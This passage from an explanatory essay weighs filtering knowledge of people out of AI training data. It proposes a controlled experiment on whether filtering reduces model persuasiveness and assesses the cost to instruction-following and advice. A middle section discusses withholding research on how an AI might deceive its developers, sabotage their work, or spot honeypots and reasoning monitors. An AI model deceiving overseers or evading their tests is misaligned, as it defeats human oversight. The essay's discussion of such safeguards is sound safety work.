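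The missing experiment would start with at least four models trained from scratch. The first would train on the full dataset. The second would train on the same data without anything about psychology, sales or rhetoric, and the third would also lose every passage that describes what someone thinks, wants or feels. The fourth would lose as much text as the third, but chosen at random. Without the fourth model, researchers couldn't tell whether the third was less persuasive because it couldn't model people or because it had trained on less text and wrote worse.

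Researchers would then randomly assign people to talk with one of the models, and measure their beliefs and behavior before and after. They would repeat the test with a guide to persuasion in the prompt, and again after training the models on a few thousand real conversations. If the third model's influence returned in either case, the filter would protect people only from a system without access to such material.

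The experiment would be expensive but feasible. If changes in opinion on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models would require about 2,450 people for each model, far fewer than took part in the largest persuasion study. The models would need to be able to hold a conversation, which rules out the smallest ones that Rathi and Radford trained.

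In the persuasion studies, models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, so the second model might lose little of its influence on political questions. The third might lose more, but it might also process ordinary writing too poorly to be worth using.

### A narrower target

A developer could instead withhold knowledge of how people oversee AI. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about *honeypots* (staged opportunities to misbehave) and about how overseers monitor a model's reasoning. They expect their results to extend to these subjects but haven't tested this.

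This material is much more like medicine than psychology. It is recent, uses distinctive terms, and makes up a tiny share of what people write. An AI that had never read about honeypots would find it harder to recognise one, although it might still guess that somebody was testing it. The filter would not protect a customer from a dishonest sales pitch, but it could preserve some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted audits to have. The filter would also have to cover any search tool the AI could use.

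### What ignorance of people would cost

Filtering people out of the training data would make an AI worse at following instructions. Someone who asks "Can you make this shorter?" wants a shorter version, and someone who adds "my boss will read it" probably wants a more formal tone. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether understanding such hints depends on theory of mind or is a separate skill. They cite evidence that language models handle much indirect language as people do, but struggle with humour and irony and have more trouble when the meaning depends on what somebody is thinking. A filtered model might therefore understand stock phrases but miss anything less common.

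An AI that knows less about people might also explain things badly. In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained artificial speakers to describe an image so that a listener could pick it out from others. Some speakers used a built-in model of the listener to choose between possible descriptions, and they did better when they gave this model a lot of weight. The game is simple, but a manual or a lesson also has to be clear to someone else.

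Much of this knowledge would come back when the developer turned the pretrained model into an assistant, because that step usually relies on example conversations and people's ratings of answers. The implicit human models that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about in 2019 would also come back. If the developer filtered the conversations and ratings as strictly as the pretraining text, few would be left.

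How much users would lose would depend on which knowledge was missing. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five language models 30 requests for advice from people with invented lives. Some models received facts about the person asking. These facts made the advice more useful, but they also raised the share of answers in which the models invented things from at most 1% to 3.7–11.7%. Other models received no personal facts, only a list of what they didn't know, such as the person's health, deadlines, dependants and feelings. The list reduced the share of answers that another AI judged to contain harmful advice from 4.7–19.0% to 1.0–10.3%.

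An assistant can do quite well without a file on its user, as long as it knows what people's lives generally contain. For example, it can ask someone considering a job in another city whether a partner or child would have to move too, which an assistant trained on text without people in it wouldn't know to ask.
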